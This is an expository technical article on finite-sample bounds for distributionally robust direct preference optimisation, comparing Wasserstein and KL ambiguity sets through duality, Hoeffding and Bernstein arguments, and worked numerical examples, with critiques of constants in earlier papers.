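# How much preference data distributionally robust learning needs: finite-sample bounds for worst-case losses over Wasserstein and KL ambiguity sets

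## Preference data, the DPO loss and the worst-case objective

Distributionally robust preference learning trains language models on human judgements so that they still perform tolerably well when their users differ from the people who gave the judgements. In preference learning, people compare two responses to the same prompt, and training adjusts the model towards the kind of response they choose. Adding distributionally robust optimisation replaces the average loss on the data set with the largest average loss over a family of distributions close to the data. A learner with n comparisons can minimise only an estimate of that largest average. How large n must be for the estimate to lead to nearly the right model depends on what "nearly right" means.

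A labeller sees a prompt asking how to request a pay rise, along with two responses, one of three blunt sentences and the other a page of careful advice, and picks the blunt one. This choice is recorded as a preference pair $z=(s,a^1,a^2,y)$, where $s$ is the prompt, $a^1$ and $a^2$ are the responses, and the label $y$ is 1 if the labeller preferred $a^1$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose that 70 per cent of the labellers would choose the blunt response, but only 40 per cent of the model's eventual users would. A model that has learned the labellers' preferences perfectly will then give most users the response they like less.

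Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, trace such gaps to geography, demography, language and changing social trends. Besides differing in taste, users may ask about different subjects, or belong to the same groups as the labellers but in different proportions. *TPO* (2026) treats each of these shifts separately. Most of the theory uses a simpler formulation that treats them all as changes in one joint distribution over $z$. In the model of Xu and colleagues, a prompt comes from a prompt distribution, an existing language model independently generates two responses to it, and a random draw decides the label. The resulting distribution of $z$ is the nominal distribution $P^\circ$.

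### From comparisons to the DPO loss

The label needs a probability model, and the usual choice is that of Bradley and Terry, which dates from 1952. It assigns every response a hidden reward $r^*(s,a)$ and lets the difference in reward fix the odds:

$$P^*(a^1\succ a^2\mid s)=\sigma\big(r^*(s,a^1)-r^*(s,a^2)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

A 70 per cent preference corresponds to a reward difference of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, and a 40 per cent preference corresponds to about −0.41. The model cannot distinguish a crowd of people who each waver from a crowd split into two groups with firm, opposing preferences, because both produce the same labels.

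Given a reward function, one still has to turn it into a policy, that is, a rule $\pi(a\mid s)$ that gives each possible response a probability. Raising the reward without restraint would let the policy drift into odd text that happens to score well, so the standard objective charges for distance from a reference policy $\pi_{\rm ref}$, typically the model as it stood before preference training:

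$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_{s}\Big[\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)}[r(s,a)]-\beta\,D_{\rm KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref}(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big].$$

$D_{\rm KL}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is also used below for a different purpose. The parameter β sets how strongly the objective penalizes departures from the reference policy, so a large β keeps the policy close to it.

This objective has an explicit solution, $\pi^*(a\mid s)\propto \pi_{\rm ref}(a\mid s)\exp(r(s,a)/\beta)$. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, read the formula backwards. Solving it for the reward gives $r(s,a)=\beta\log\big(\pi^*(a\mid s)/\pi_{\rm ref}(a\mid s)\big)$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone, and that term drops out of any difference between two responses to the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry probability therefore needs no separate reward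 model. For a policy $\pi_\theta$ with parameter θ, define the preference score

$$h_\theta(s,a^1,a^2)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^1\mid s)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(a^1\mid s)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^2\mid s)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(a^2\mid s)},$$

which says how much more the policy has raised $a^1$ than $a^2$, relative to the reference. The loss of direct preference optimization (DPO) on one pair is the negative log-probability of the label:

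$$\ell(z;\theta)=-y\log\sigma(\beta h_\theta)-(1-y)\log\sigma(-\beta h_\theta).$$

For the pay-rise prompt, the policy equals the reference before training, so the score is 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.693, whatever the label. With plenty of data from the labellers, DPO raises βh to 0.85 and lowers their average loss to 0.611. Among the users, the same policy has an average loss of 0.865, so training has made it worse for them than the reference. Rafailov and colleagues listed behaviour outside the training distribution among the open questions about DPO.

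### Two ways to surround a distribution

Distributionally robust learning chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case loss over all distributions within a radius ρ of the data distribution. These distributions form the ambiguity set, whose shape depends on the choice of distance.

The Wasserstein distance measures the effort of turning one distribution into another. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, use the picture of reshaping a pile of sand: the work depends on how much sand moves and on how far. Formally, one fixes a metric $d$ on the set of possible data points and an order $p\ge 1$, and sets

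$$W_p(P,Q)=\Big(\inf_{\pi\in\Pi(P,Q)}\int d(z,z')^p\,\pi(dz,dz')\Big)^{1/p},$$

where $\Pi(P,Q)$ contains every transport plan, meaning every joint distribution whose two marginals are P and Q. (Xu and colleagues print the definition without the root, but the term $\rho^p$ in their later formulas fits the version with it.)

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL for short, instead compares probabilities point by point:

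$$D_{\rm KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\int \log\frac{dP}{dQ}\,dP.$$

The KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$ is infinite if P gives positive probability to an event that has probability zero under Q. Zhu and colleagues give the example of two distributions, one with all its probability on a point $x$ and the other with all its probability on a point $y$. Their Wasserstein distance of order 1 is $d(x,y)$, while their KL divergence is infinite unless the points coincide.

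For the adversary this makes a practical difference. Suppose that only three preference pairs are possible, and that the centre of the ambiguity set divides its weight equally between $z_1$ and $z_2$. The pair $z_3$, on which the current policy does badly, does not occur at the centre. Let $z_3$ lie at distance 1 from $z_2$ and 3 from $z_1$, with $z_1$ and $z_2$ a distance 2 apart. The adversary's best moves at radius 0.1 are these:

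| Pair | Loss | Weight at the centre | Worst case, KL set | Worst case, Wasserstein set (p = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| z₂ | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| z₃ | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Average loss | | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

In the KL set, the adversary can only shift weight from $z_1$ to $z_2$, so no radius can push the average loss above 0.9, the highest loss at the centre. In the Wasserstein set, the adversary moves a tenth of the total weight from $z_2$ to the unseen $z_3$, and a larger radius would bring the average closer to 2. The two radii have the same numerical value but aren't comparable, because the KL radius is in units of log-probability and the Wasserstein radius is in units of $d$.

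The contrast is even sharper when the sets are centred on a sample. Let $P_n$ be the empirical distribution, which gives weight 1/n to each of the n observed pairs. A KL set around $P_n$ contains only reweightings of those pairs, with weights $w_i$ that satisfy $\sum_i w_i\log(n w_i)\le\rho$. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) also defines sets of this kind through weights on the observed points. If $P^\circ$ gives any probability to a pair missing from the sample, as is practically always the case with free-text prompts, no KL set around $P_n$ contains $P^\circ$. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, object that KL sets therefore typically fail as confidence regions for the true distribution, whereas Wasserstein sets of suitable radius can serve as such. The KL version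 of DPO can still be used, because a finite-sample bound can compare the worst case around $P_n$ directly with the worst case around $P^\circ$, without either set containing the other's centre.

One difficulty specific to Wasserstein sets is choosing the metric, which defines how far apart two prompts are, or two essays, or a label and its opposite. The theorems hold for whatever metric is chosen, but if it doesn't match what people regard as similar, the worst case may involve shifts that no real population would produce.

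### The population problem and its empirical copy

With $D$ standing for either measure, the worst-case loss comes in two versions, which differ only in the centre:

$$L(\theta)=\sup_{P:\,D(P,P^\circ)\le\rho}\mathbb E_{z\sim P}[\ell(z;\theta)],\qquad L_n(\theta)=\sup_{P:\,D(P,P_n)\le\rho}\mathbb E_{z\sim P}[\ell(z;\theta)].$$

The left-hand objective is the population version, and its minimiser $\theta^{\rm rob}$ is the robust optimum. We can't compute $\theta^{\rm rob}$ because we don't know $P^\circ$, so the learner minimises the empirical version on the right and obtains $\hat\theta_n$.

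The robust optimum generally differs from the policy that ordinary DPO would reach with unlimited data, as the pay-rise prompt shows. Suppose the adversary can alter only the share q of people who prefer the blunt reply, which is 0.7 among the labellers. With u = βh, where h is the policy's score, the average loss is $\log(1+e^u)-qu$, so against any policy that favours the blunt reply the adversary picks the smallest q in reach. A KL radius of about 0.023 allows q to fall to 0.6, and the robust choice is then u = 0.41, about half the value ordinary DPO would choose. The users' distribution, with q = 0.4, lies at a KL divergence of 0.19 from the labellers'. A set of that radius admits every q from 0.40 to about 0.95, so either reply could be the majority preference. The robust choice is then u = 0, which leaves the reference policy unchanged on this prompt. Its worst-case loss is 0.693, against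 0.865 for the ordinary DPO policy. Because a radius this large prevents the policy from learning anything from the comparison, the choice of radius, discussed in a later section, is very important.

### Log-linear policies and the ceiling on the loss

Finite-sample theory needs to know how large the loss can get, since a rare pair with an enormous loss could upset any average. For a general language model there is no useful limit. Both of the papers at the centre of this literature therefore work with log-linear policies,

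$$\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\big(\theta\cdot\psi(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\theta\cdot\psi(s,a')\big)},$$

where ψ is a fixed map that turns each prompt and response into a vector of d features, of length at most 1, and θ is a vector in $\mathbb R^d$ of length at most B. One may think of a network whose inner layers stay frozen while training adjusts only the last one.

The ceiling follows in three lines. In the difference of log-probabilities between two responses to the same prompt, the denominator cancels. If the reference policy is also log-linear, with parameter $\theta_{\rm ref}$, the score becomes

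$$h_\theta(s,a^1,a^2)=(\theta-\theta_{\rm ref})\cdot\big(\psi(s,a^1)-\psi(s,a^2)\big).$$

Each factor is a difference of two vectors, the first of length at most 2B and the second of length at most 2, so $|h_\theta|\le 4B$. The loss on a pair is $\log(1+e^{-\beta h_\theta})$ or $\log(1+e^{\beta h_\theta})$, depending on the label, and hence

$$0<\ell(z;\theta)\le K=\log\big(1+e^{4\beta B}\big).$$

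With β = 0.1, the upper bound on the loss is 0.91 for B = 1 and 4.02 for B = 10, and beyond that it grows almost in proportion to βB. The bound is useful here because it holds for every possible preference pair, including any the adversary constructs. The derivation also requires the reference policy to satisfy the limit B. Xu and colleagues state this assumption only for the policies under training, then apply it to $\theta_{\rm ref}$ in the proof. A reference policy from outside the class could make the score exceed 4B.

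The log-linear form also makes the loss on each pair convex in θ, because $h_\theta$ is linear in θ, and the worst case over any collection of distributions is then convex too. Xu and colleagues remark that their analysis extends to smooth, twice-differentiable neural networks, but this seems optimistic. A network's own curvature adds a term to the second derivative of the loss that can take either sign, and their argument from loss to parameters relies on that term being absent.

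### What a sample-complexity bound can be about

A sample-complexity bound guarantees that some error is at most ε(n, δ) with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the n pairs. Solving for n gives a number of pairs that suffices for a given accuracy. That number depends heavily on the exponent of n in the bound. Cutting the error to a tenth takes a hundred times as much data if the error shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$, and ten thousand times as much if it shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$.

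In robust preference learning "some error" can mean four different things.

- The loss deviation, $|L(\theta)-L_n(\theta)|$, is the gap between the true and the estimated worst-case loss of one particular policy. It concerns the accuracy of a measurement, and no learning enters into it.
- The excess worst-case loss, $L(\hat\theta_n)-L(\theta^{\rm rob})$, tells how much worse the learned policy is than the best available one, when each meets its own worst distribution around $P^\circ$.
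- The parameter error, $\|\hat\theta_n-\theta^{\rm rob}\|$, is the distance between the learned parameter and the robust optimum.
- The deployed loss, $\mathbb E_{z\sim Q}[\ell(z;\hat\theta_n)]$, is the average loss under the distribution Q of the people who actually use the model.

Getting from one to the next costs something each time. A small loss deviation yields a small excess loss only if it holds at $\hat\theta_n$ as well as at $\theta^{\rm rob}$, and the learner picked $\hat\theta_n$ after looking at the data. A small excess loss yields a small parameter error only if the worst-case loss curves upwards in every direction, which requires pairs whose features differ in every direction (the coverage condition). And for the deployed loss, the definition of the supremum gives

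$$\mathbb E_{z\sim Q}[\ell(z;\hat\theta_n)]\ \le\ L(\hat\theta_n)\ =\ L(\theta^{\rm rob})+\text{excess worst-case loss}$$

provided that Q lies in the ambiguity set around $P^\circ$. More data shrinks the last term. It does nothing about $L(\theta^{\rm rob})$, which in the pay-rise example was no better than the untrained model, and it cannot bring a distant Q inside the set. Even a low deployed loss certifies only that the policy ranks given pairs of responses as users would, whereas a deployed model writes its own.

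Xu and colleagues prove that the squared parameter error is at most of order $n^{-1/2}$ for both the Wasserstein and the KL version of DPO, and of order $n^{-1}$ for ordinary DPO. They leave open whether the robust versions can match the faster rate. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, object that this analysis proves its loss bound for a policy fixed in advance and then applies it to the policy chosen from the data. They supply the missing step for their own related method, which fits reward differences by squared loss, and claim a squared error of order $d/n$ for it, provided that the radius of the ambiguity set shrinks as n grows. They claim the same rate for the two robust versions of DPO, using the same techniques.

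## Bounding the error for one fixed policy

For a policy parameter θ chosen before collecting any data, we want to bound how far the estimated worst-case loss $L_n(\theta)$ can lie from the true value $L(\theta)$. The corresponding bound for the ordinary average loss is standard, since the average of n independent numbers between 0 and K usually differs from its expectation by order $K/\sqrt n$. The worst-case loss is harder to bound because it is the largest of infinitely many averages, and the set of distributions that defines them changes with the sample. Duality turns this supremum over distributions into a minimum over a single number. The quantity to minimise is an ordinary average under the centre of the ambiguity set, or a simple function of such an average.

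### A price in place of a budget

In the Wasserstein problem, the adversary may move probability from each pair $z$ to other pairs $z'$, as long as the average of $d(z',z)^p$ stays within a budget of $\rho^p$. Now replace the budget with a price. The adversary may move as much as it likes, but pays η per unit of transport and receives a lump sum of $\eta\rho^p$ in advance. Every move that fitted the budget is still possible, and the lump sum covers its cost, so the adversary does at least as well as before. In symbols, let P be any distribution within radius ρ of $P^\circ$, and let π be a transport plan from $P^\circ$ to P that respects the budget. Then for every η ≥ 0,

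$$\mathbb E_{P}[\ell]\ \le\ \mathbb E_\pi[\ell(z';\theta)]+\eta\big(\rho^p-\mathbb E_\pi[d(z',z)^p]\big)\ \le\ \eta\rho^p+\mathbb E_{z\sim P^\circ}\Big[\sup_{z'}\{\ell(z';\theta)-\eta\,d(z',z)^p\}\Big].$$

The first step adds a quantity that can't be negative. The second lets the adversary choose the most profitable destination for each $z$ separately. P has disappeared from the right-hand side, so that side is an upper limit on the worst-case loss at every price, and the lowest such limit comes from the best price. Strong duality is the theorem that this lowest limit is exact:

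$$L^{W}(\theta)=\min_{\eta\ge0}\Big\{\eta\rho^p+\mathbb E_{z\sim P^\circ}[\varphi_\eta(z;\theta)]\Big\},\qquad \varphi_\eta(z;\theta)=\sup_{z'}\{\ell(z';\theta)-\eta\,d(z',z)^p\}.$$

Xu and colleagues take the theorem from Gao and Kleywegt. It requires that the loss grow no faster than $d^p$, since otherwise the adversary could move a small amount of probability very far away and raise the expected loss without limit. With log-linear policies, the loss is at most K, so it meets this condition. Xu and colleagues also assume a bounded data space, but a bounded loss is enough.

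With the three preference pairs from the previous section, the adversary's best move was to shift weight from $z_2$ to $z_3$, which is a distance of 1 away and has a loss 1.1 higher. At η = 1.1, the distance penalty for this move equals the increase in loss, and no other move increases the loss by more than its penalty, so $\varphi_\eta$ equals the loss at both pairs that carry weight. The dual value is then 1.1 × 0.1 + 0.60 = 0.71, which matches the direct calculation.

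The empirical worst-case loss has the same dual with $P_n$ in place of $P^\circ$. To compare the two minima, one needs only the inequality

$$\big|\inf f-\inf g\big|\ \le\ \sup|f-g|,$$

which holds because, at a point where g is smallest, f can't exceed g by more than the largest gap between them, and the same is true with f and g exchanged. The term $\eta\rho^p$ is common to both objectives and cancels. What remains is

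$$\big|L^{W}(\theta)-L^{W}_n(\theta)\big|\ \le\ \sup_{\eta\ge0}\Big|\mathbb E_{P^\circ}[\varphi_\eta]-\mathbb E_{P_n}[\varphi_\eta]\Big|,$$

the deviation of a sample average from its expectation.

### The Wasserstein bound

The transform $\varphi_\eta$ has the same range as the loss, $[0,K]$. The adversary can always leave a pair where it is, so $\varphi_\eta(z;\theta)\ge\ell(z;\theta)\ge0$. Moving a pair subtracts a nonnegative penalty from the loss, so $\varphi_\eta$ can't exceed the largest loss, which is at most $K$.

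Hoeffding's inequality then applies. If $X_1,\dots,X_n$ are independent draws from one distribution on an interval of width R, their average $\bar X_n$ satisfies

$$\Pr\big(|\bar X_n-\mathbb E X|\ge t\big)\ \le\ 2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{2nt^2}{R^2}\Big).$$

Set the right-hand side equal to δ, solve for t and put R = K. For one θ and one η fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\Big|\mathbb E_{P^\circ}[\varphi_\eta]-\mathbb E_{P_n}[\varphi_\eta]\Big|\ \le\ K\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

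This is the bound in Lemma 9 of Xu and colleagues, and Hoeffding's inequality gives the same bound for the ordinary DPO loss. It does not depend explicitly on the radius, the metric or the number of features d. With 10,000 pairs and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.012 for K = 0.91 (β = 0.1 and B = 1) and 0.055 for K = 4.02 (B = 10). Reducing the bound to 0.01 would take about 15,000 pairs in the first case and 300,000 in the second.

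Lemma 9 fixes the policy but claims the bound for the supremum over all η, on the ground that K doesn't depend on η. That doesn't follow from Hoeffding's inequality for each η separately, and the next section supplies the missing argument. For one direction, though, a single η is enough. Let η* be the best price in the population problem, which doesn't depend on the data. The empirical minimum is no larger than the empirical objective at η*, so

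$$L^W_n(\theta)-L^W(\theta)\ \le\ \mathbb E_{P_n}[\varphi_{\eta^*}]-\mathbb E_{P^\circ}[\varphi_{\eta^*}],$$

and one application of Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the estimate can overshoot. Averaged over all possible samples, the right-hand side is zero. The empirical worst-case loss is therefore too low on average, or at best correct, which is an awkward bias for a method meant to be cautious. An undershoot is harder to control because it involves the price that minimises the empirical objective, and that price depends on the sample.

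The search for the best price can at least stop at a known point. Since $\varphi_\eta\ge0$, the dual objective at η is at least $\eta\rho^p$, while at η = 0 it is at most K. A minimiser must therefore satisfy

$$\eta\ \le\ \frac{K}{\rho^p}$$

in both the population and the empirical problem. For $\rho=0.1$, $p=1$ and K = 0.91, this means prices between 0 and 9.1.

### The older route: a ball that contains the truth

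Much of the earlier theory of Wasserstein robustness, including that of Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, uses the ball around $P_n$ as a confidence region, so the ball must contain $P^\circ$ with high probability. When it does, the empirical worst-case loss bounds the expected loss under $P^\circ$ from above for every policy at once, because containment does not depend on the loss.

Containment also yields a bound on the error studied here. Suppose that $W_1(P^\circ,P_n)\le r$. By the triangle inequality, every distribution within ρ of $P^\circ$ lies within ρ + r of $P_n$, so the population worst case at radius ρ is at most the empirical worst case at radius ρ + r. Enlarging the radius by r raises the dual objective by ηr at each price, and the best price is at most K/ρ. Together with the same argument in the other direction, this gives

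$$\big|L^W(\theta)-L_n^W(\theta)\big|\ \le\ \frac{K\,r}{\rho}\qquad(p=1).$$

The radius r shrinks slowly with more data when each data point has many coordinates. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes* (Fang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard radius as order $n^{-1/\max\{2,m\}}$ for n data points with m coordinates each, citing Fournier and Guillin, and Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn. For m = 10, halving r takes about a thousand times as much data. If prompts and responses are represented by vectors of several hundred coordinates, no data set anyone could collect would be large enough to halve r.

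The slow rate is correct for the Wasserstein distance between $P_n$ and $P^\circ$. A small distance guarantees that every sufficiently smooth function has nearly the same average under both distributions, whereas the dual route requires this only for $\varphi_\eta$. Fang and colleagues argue more generally that a robust problem depends on a candidate distribution only through the expected losses of the available decisions, so controlling the whole distribution is more than the task requires. They also note that several refinements within the Wasserstein framework already avoid the slow rate.

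Their own remedy is to define the ambiguity set through the losses. The set contains the distributions, subject to a limit on the second moment, under which every decision's expected loss is at most ε above its empirical average, and ε can shrink at a rate of about $n^{-1/2}$. This guards efficiently against sampling error, but in preference learning it would defeat much of the purpose. The worst case over the set exceeds the empirical loss by at most ε for every policy, so if ε shrinks with n, the set soon stops covering a fixed difference between labellers and users. The duality analysis keeps ρ as large as the expected shift requires and still obtains a rate of $n^{-1/2}$ for the estimation error (radii that shrink with n are discussed later, with the choice of radius).

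### The KL bound

For KL sets, the price attaches to divergence instead of transport. Let τ > 0, and let P be a distribution that gives no probability to events that are impossible under $P^\circ$. Rewriting the average of $e^{\ell/\tau}$ under $P^\circ$ as an average under P and applying Jensen's inequality to the logarithm gives

$$\log\mathbb E_{P^\circ}\big[e^{\ell/\tau}\big]\ \ge\ \log\mathbb E_{P}\Big[e^{\ell/\tau}\,\frac{dP^\circ}{dP}\Big]\ \ge\ \frac{\mathbb E_P[\ell]}{\tau}-D_{\rm KL}(P\,\|\,P^\circ).$$

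For any P in the ambiguity set the divergence is at most ρ, and so $\mathbb E_P[\ell]\le\tau\rho+\tau\log\mathbb E_{P^\circ}[e^{\ell/\tau}]$. Equality is possible when P is the distribution that multiplies the weight of each pair by $e^{\ell/\tau}$ and rescales, with τ such that its divergence is exactly ρ. This gives the dual

$$L^{\rm KL}(\theta)=\inf_{\tau>0}\Big\{\tau\rho+\tau\log\mathbb E_{z\sim P^\circ}\big[e^{\ell(z;\theta)/\tau}\big]\Big\}.$$

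In the three-pair example, the best τ is about 0.64. Multiplying the two equal weights by $e^{0.3/0.64}$ and $e^{0.9/0.64}$ and normalizing gives 0.28 and 0.72, as in the table of the previous section.

An upper limit on τ follows as it did for η. The objective is at least τρ, because the loss is non-negative, and as τ approaches 0 it approaches the highest loss that occurs with positive probability, which is at most K. Hence

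$$\tau\ \le\ \frac K\rho.$$

Xu and colleagues assume that a single upper limit holds for all policies. This assumption is unnecessary if the loss is bounded above.

The error again reduces to a comparison at each value of the dual variable:

$$\big|L^{\rm KL}(\theta)-L^{\rm KL}_n(\theta)\big|\ \le\ \sup_{\tau}\ \tau\,\Big|\log\mathbb E_{P^\circ}\big[e^{\ell/\tau}\big]-\log\mathbb E_{P_n}\big[e^{\ell/\tau}\big]\Big|.$$

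Unlike the Wasserstein objective, this one contains the logarithm of an average. But the loss is never negative, so both exponential averages are at least 1, and on the half-line from 1 upwards the logarithm has slope at most 1. The difference of the logarithms is thus no larger than the difference of the averages. (Xu and colleagues reach the same point through the inequality |log(1 + x)| ≤ |x|, which fails for negative x. The slope argument repairs the step.) The variable $e^{\ell/\tau}$ lies between 1 and $e^{K/\tau}$, so Hoeffding's inequality with $R=e^{K/\tau}-1$ gives, for fixed θ and τ and with probability at least 1 − δ,

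$$\tau\,\Big|\log\mathbb E_{P^\circ}\big[e^{\ell/\tau}\big]-\log\mathbb E_{P_n}\big[e^{\ell/\tau}\big]\Big|\ \le\ \tau\big(e^{K/\tau}-1\big)\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The KL bound has the factor $\tau(e^{K/\tau}-1)$ where the Wasserstein bound has K. The two factors converge as τ grows. At K/τ = 4 the KL factor is 13 times K, and at K/τ = 10 it is 2,200 times K.

Lemma 13 of Xu and colleagues prints a different constant. In their notation τ lies between two limits $\underline\lambda$ and $\overline\lambda$, the loss is at most L, and the bound is

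$$\overline\lambda\,\sqrt{\frac{\exp(L/\underline\lambda)\,\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Hoeffding's inequality contains the square of the range, so the expression under the root should contain $\exp(2L/\underline\lambda)$, or more precisely $(\exp(L/\underline\lambda)-1)^2$. At $L/\underline\lambda=4$, the printed factor is 7.4 after taking the root, while the argument in the proof gives 53.6. Because n is also under the root, achieving the same error bound takes about 53 times as many pairs. The mistake also affects the theorem on the policy parameter, but it does not change the exponent of n.

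A different argument gets back to the printed size. The slope argument throws away the denominator in $d\log x=dx/x$, and the denominator matters, because when the average of $e^{\ell/\tau}$ is large, the same absolute error is a smaller relative one. A random variable between 1 and M has a standard deviation of at most $(M-1)/(2\sqrt M)$ times its mean. Take $M=e^{K/\tau}$ and use Bernstein's inequality, a refinement of Hoeffding's that works with the variance. For a fixed τ, the leading term of the bound is then

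$$\tau\,e^{K/(2\tau)}\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

with the exponent that Xu and colleagues print. The remainder shrinks like 1/n but has $e^{K/\tau}$ in its numerator, so the improvement only helps once n is well above $e^{K/\tau}$.

The factor $\overline\lambda$ also makes the bound looser than necessary. Xu and colleagues bound τ and the exponential separately by their largest values, which never occur together. The product $\tau(e^{K/\tau}-1)$ falls as τ rises, so its maximum is at the lower end of the interval. With ρ = 0.1, an upper limit of 10K and a lower limit of K/4, bounding the product directly cuts the constant by a factor of 40. The separate bound is also proportional to the upper limit K/ρ, which goes to infinity as ρ goes to 0, so it gets worse as the robust problem approaches the ordinary one. The product instead tends to K, the ordinary Hoeffding constant.

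### When the dual variable reaches zero

These results require τ to be bounded away from 0. With K = 0.91, τ = 0.1 and 10,000 pairs, the Hoeffding bound is vacuous: it is about 12.5, more than ten times the largest possible loss.

Hu and Hong worked out when the best τ is exactly 0, in a proposition that Xu and colleagues restate. Let κ be the probability, under the centre, that the loss takes its highest value. The minimum lies at τ = 0 if and only if this highest value is finite, κ is positive and

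$$\rho\ \ge\ \log(1/\kappa).$$

The adversary's most extreme choice is to discard every pair except those with the highest loss. The resulting distribution has a KL divergence of log(1/κ) from the centre, so if the radius is at least that large, the worst-case loss is the highest loss. This threshold is 4.6 if one pair in a hundred has the highest loss, and 0.69 if half of them do.

Xu and colleagues set this case aside because κ is usually tiny and the condition is "almost never true for a reasonable ρ". They then assume a positive lower limit for τ that depends only on the problem. The reference policy, which is in their class, violates this assumption. It has a score of 0 and a loss of log 2 on every pair, so κ = 1, log(1/κ) = 0 and the best τ is 0 for every radius. Policies close to it also rule out a positive lower limit, because when the losses have a small standard deviation s, the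 best τ is about $s/\sqrt{2\rho}$, which goes to 0 as s does.

This exception matters little for a single policy. Subtracting a constant from the loss lowers $L^{\rm KL}$ and $L_n^{\rm KL}$ by the same amount, so their difference doesn't change. We can therefore subtract the policy's smallest loss and replace K in the bound with the spread between its largest and smallest losses. Near the reference policy, the spread and τ shrink together, so their ratio can stay moderate. A proof needs a lower limit on τ relative to the spread, which Xu and colleagues don't state.

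Estimation can still be possible when the best τ is 0. If ρ exceeds log(1/κ) by a comfortable margin, the population worst case is the highest loss and the empirical worst case is the highest loss in the sample. The two coincide as soon as the sample contains one of the worst pairs. With κ = 0.01, a sample of 300 pairs contains one in 95 per cent of cases. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) describes the corresponding regime for an agent that acts over many steps. Once the radius reaches the logarithm of 1/p_min, where p_min is the smallest positive probability of any next state, the adversary puts all weight on the worst next state. The number of samples needed is then proportional to 1/p_min and doesn't depend on the desired accuracy. At least in this regime, then, the Hoeffding bound blows up near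 τ = 0 because of the proof technique.

### How much of the exponential constant is real

A distribution with only two loss values makes it possible to compare the bound with the actual error. Let a policy have a loss of 1 with probability p and a loss of 0 otherwise (p is a probability from here on, no longer the order of the Wasserstein distance), and let ρ = 0.1. In the KL set the adversary can raise the probability of the loss to the value q that solves

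$$q\log\frac qp+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}=0.1,$$

and q is the worst-case loss. For p = 0.10 it is about 0.257, and for p = 0.12 about 0.287. A learner whose sample suggests 0.12 when the truth is 0.10 is off by 0.02 in the ordinary loss and by 0.03 in the worst-case loss. In a Wasserstein set of order 1, with a distance of 1 between the harmful and the harmless pair, the worst case would be p + 0.1 and the error would stay at 0.02.

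The growth of a small error under KL is the derivative

$$\frac{dq}{dp}=\frac{\tau\,(q-p)}{p(1-p)},\qquad\text{where}\quad e^{1/\tau}=\frac{q(1-p)}{p(1-q)}.$$

At p = 0.001 the growth is tenfold, close to the exponential factor $\tau(e^{1/\tau}-1)$, which is 10.4. An error in the estimated frequency of a rare and costly pair therefore does grow by about that factor. But the absolute sampling error in an event's frequency is also smaller when the event is rare. The table shows both effects for a sample of 100,000 pairs. The typical error is one standard error of the estimated worst case, by linear approximation, and the last column is the Hoeffding bound at δ = 0.05 with the best τ.

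| Probability of the loss | KL worst case | Growth of a small error | Typical error | Hoeffding bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.257 | 1.5 | 0.0015 | 0.008 |
| 0.01 | 0.081 | 3.3 | 0.0010 | 0.015 |
| 0.001 | 0.037 | 10 | 0.0010 | 0.044 |
| 0.0001 | 0.023 | 41 | 0.0013 | 0.18 |

As the growth factor rises from 1.5 to 41, the typical error hardly changes, but the Hoeffding bound rises more than twentyfold. This is because the bound depends only on the range of $e^{\ell/\tau}$, not on how rarely its values come near the top of that range.

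For a general loss, the large-sample standard error of the KL worst case is

$$\tau\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}_{P^\circ}(w)}{n}},\qquad w(z)=\frac{e^{\ell(z;\theta)/\tau}}{\mathbb E_{P^\circ}[e^{\ell/\tau}]},$$

where $w$ is the factor by which the adversary multiplies the weight of each pair. The error is large when the adversary concentrates on a few pairs, since the estimate then rests on those few. In the two-point example the variance of $w$ is $(q-p)^2/(p(1-p))$, which is 0.27 at p = 0.1 and 1.3 at p = 0.001.

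For very small p, this variance grows like 1/p, up to logarithms, and so does the number of pairs needed for a given accuracy. The Hoeffding bound requires more pairs, on the order of 1/p², because $e^{1/\tau}$ is roughly q/p in the example and the range enters the bound squared. Some dependence on 1/p is unavoidable. When p = 0.001, more than a third of samples of 1,000 pairs contain no harmful pair, and from these the learner estimates a worst-case loss of 0 instead of 0.037.

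Robust reinforcement learning has gone through the same correction. An agent moves between states by choosing actions, and the ambiguity set surrounds the distribution of the next state. Each planning step involves the KL dual, with the value of the next state as the loss. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent discounts future ones, so values lie between 0 and an effective horizon H, which is 100 for a discount factor of 0.99. H takes the place of K, and early bounds on the number of samples contained a factor of exp(H), which is about $3\times10^{43}$ at H = 100. *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (2022) lists one that is proportional to both exp(O(H)) and 1/ρ², so it grows without limit as the radius ρ shrinks to 0.

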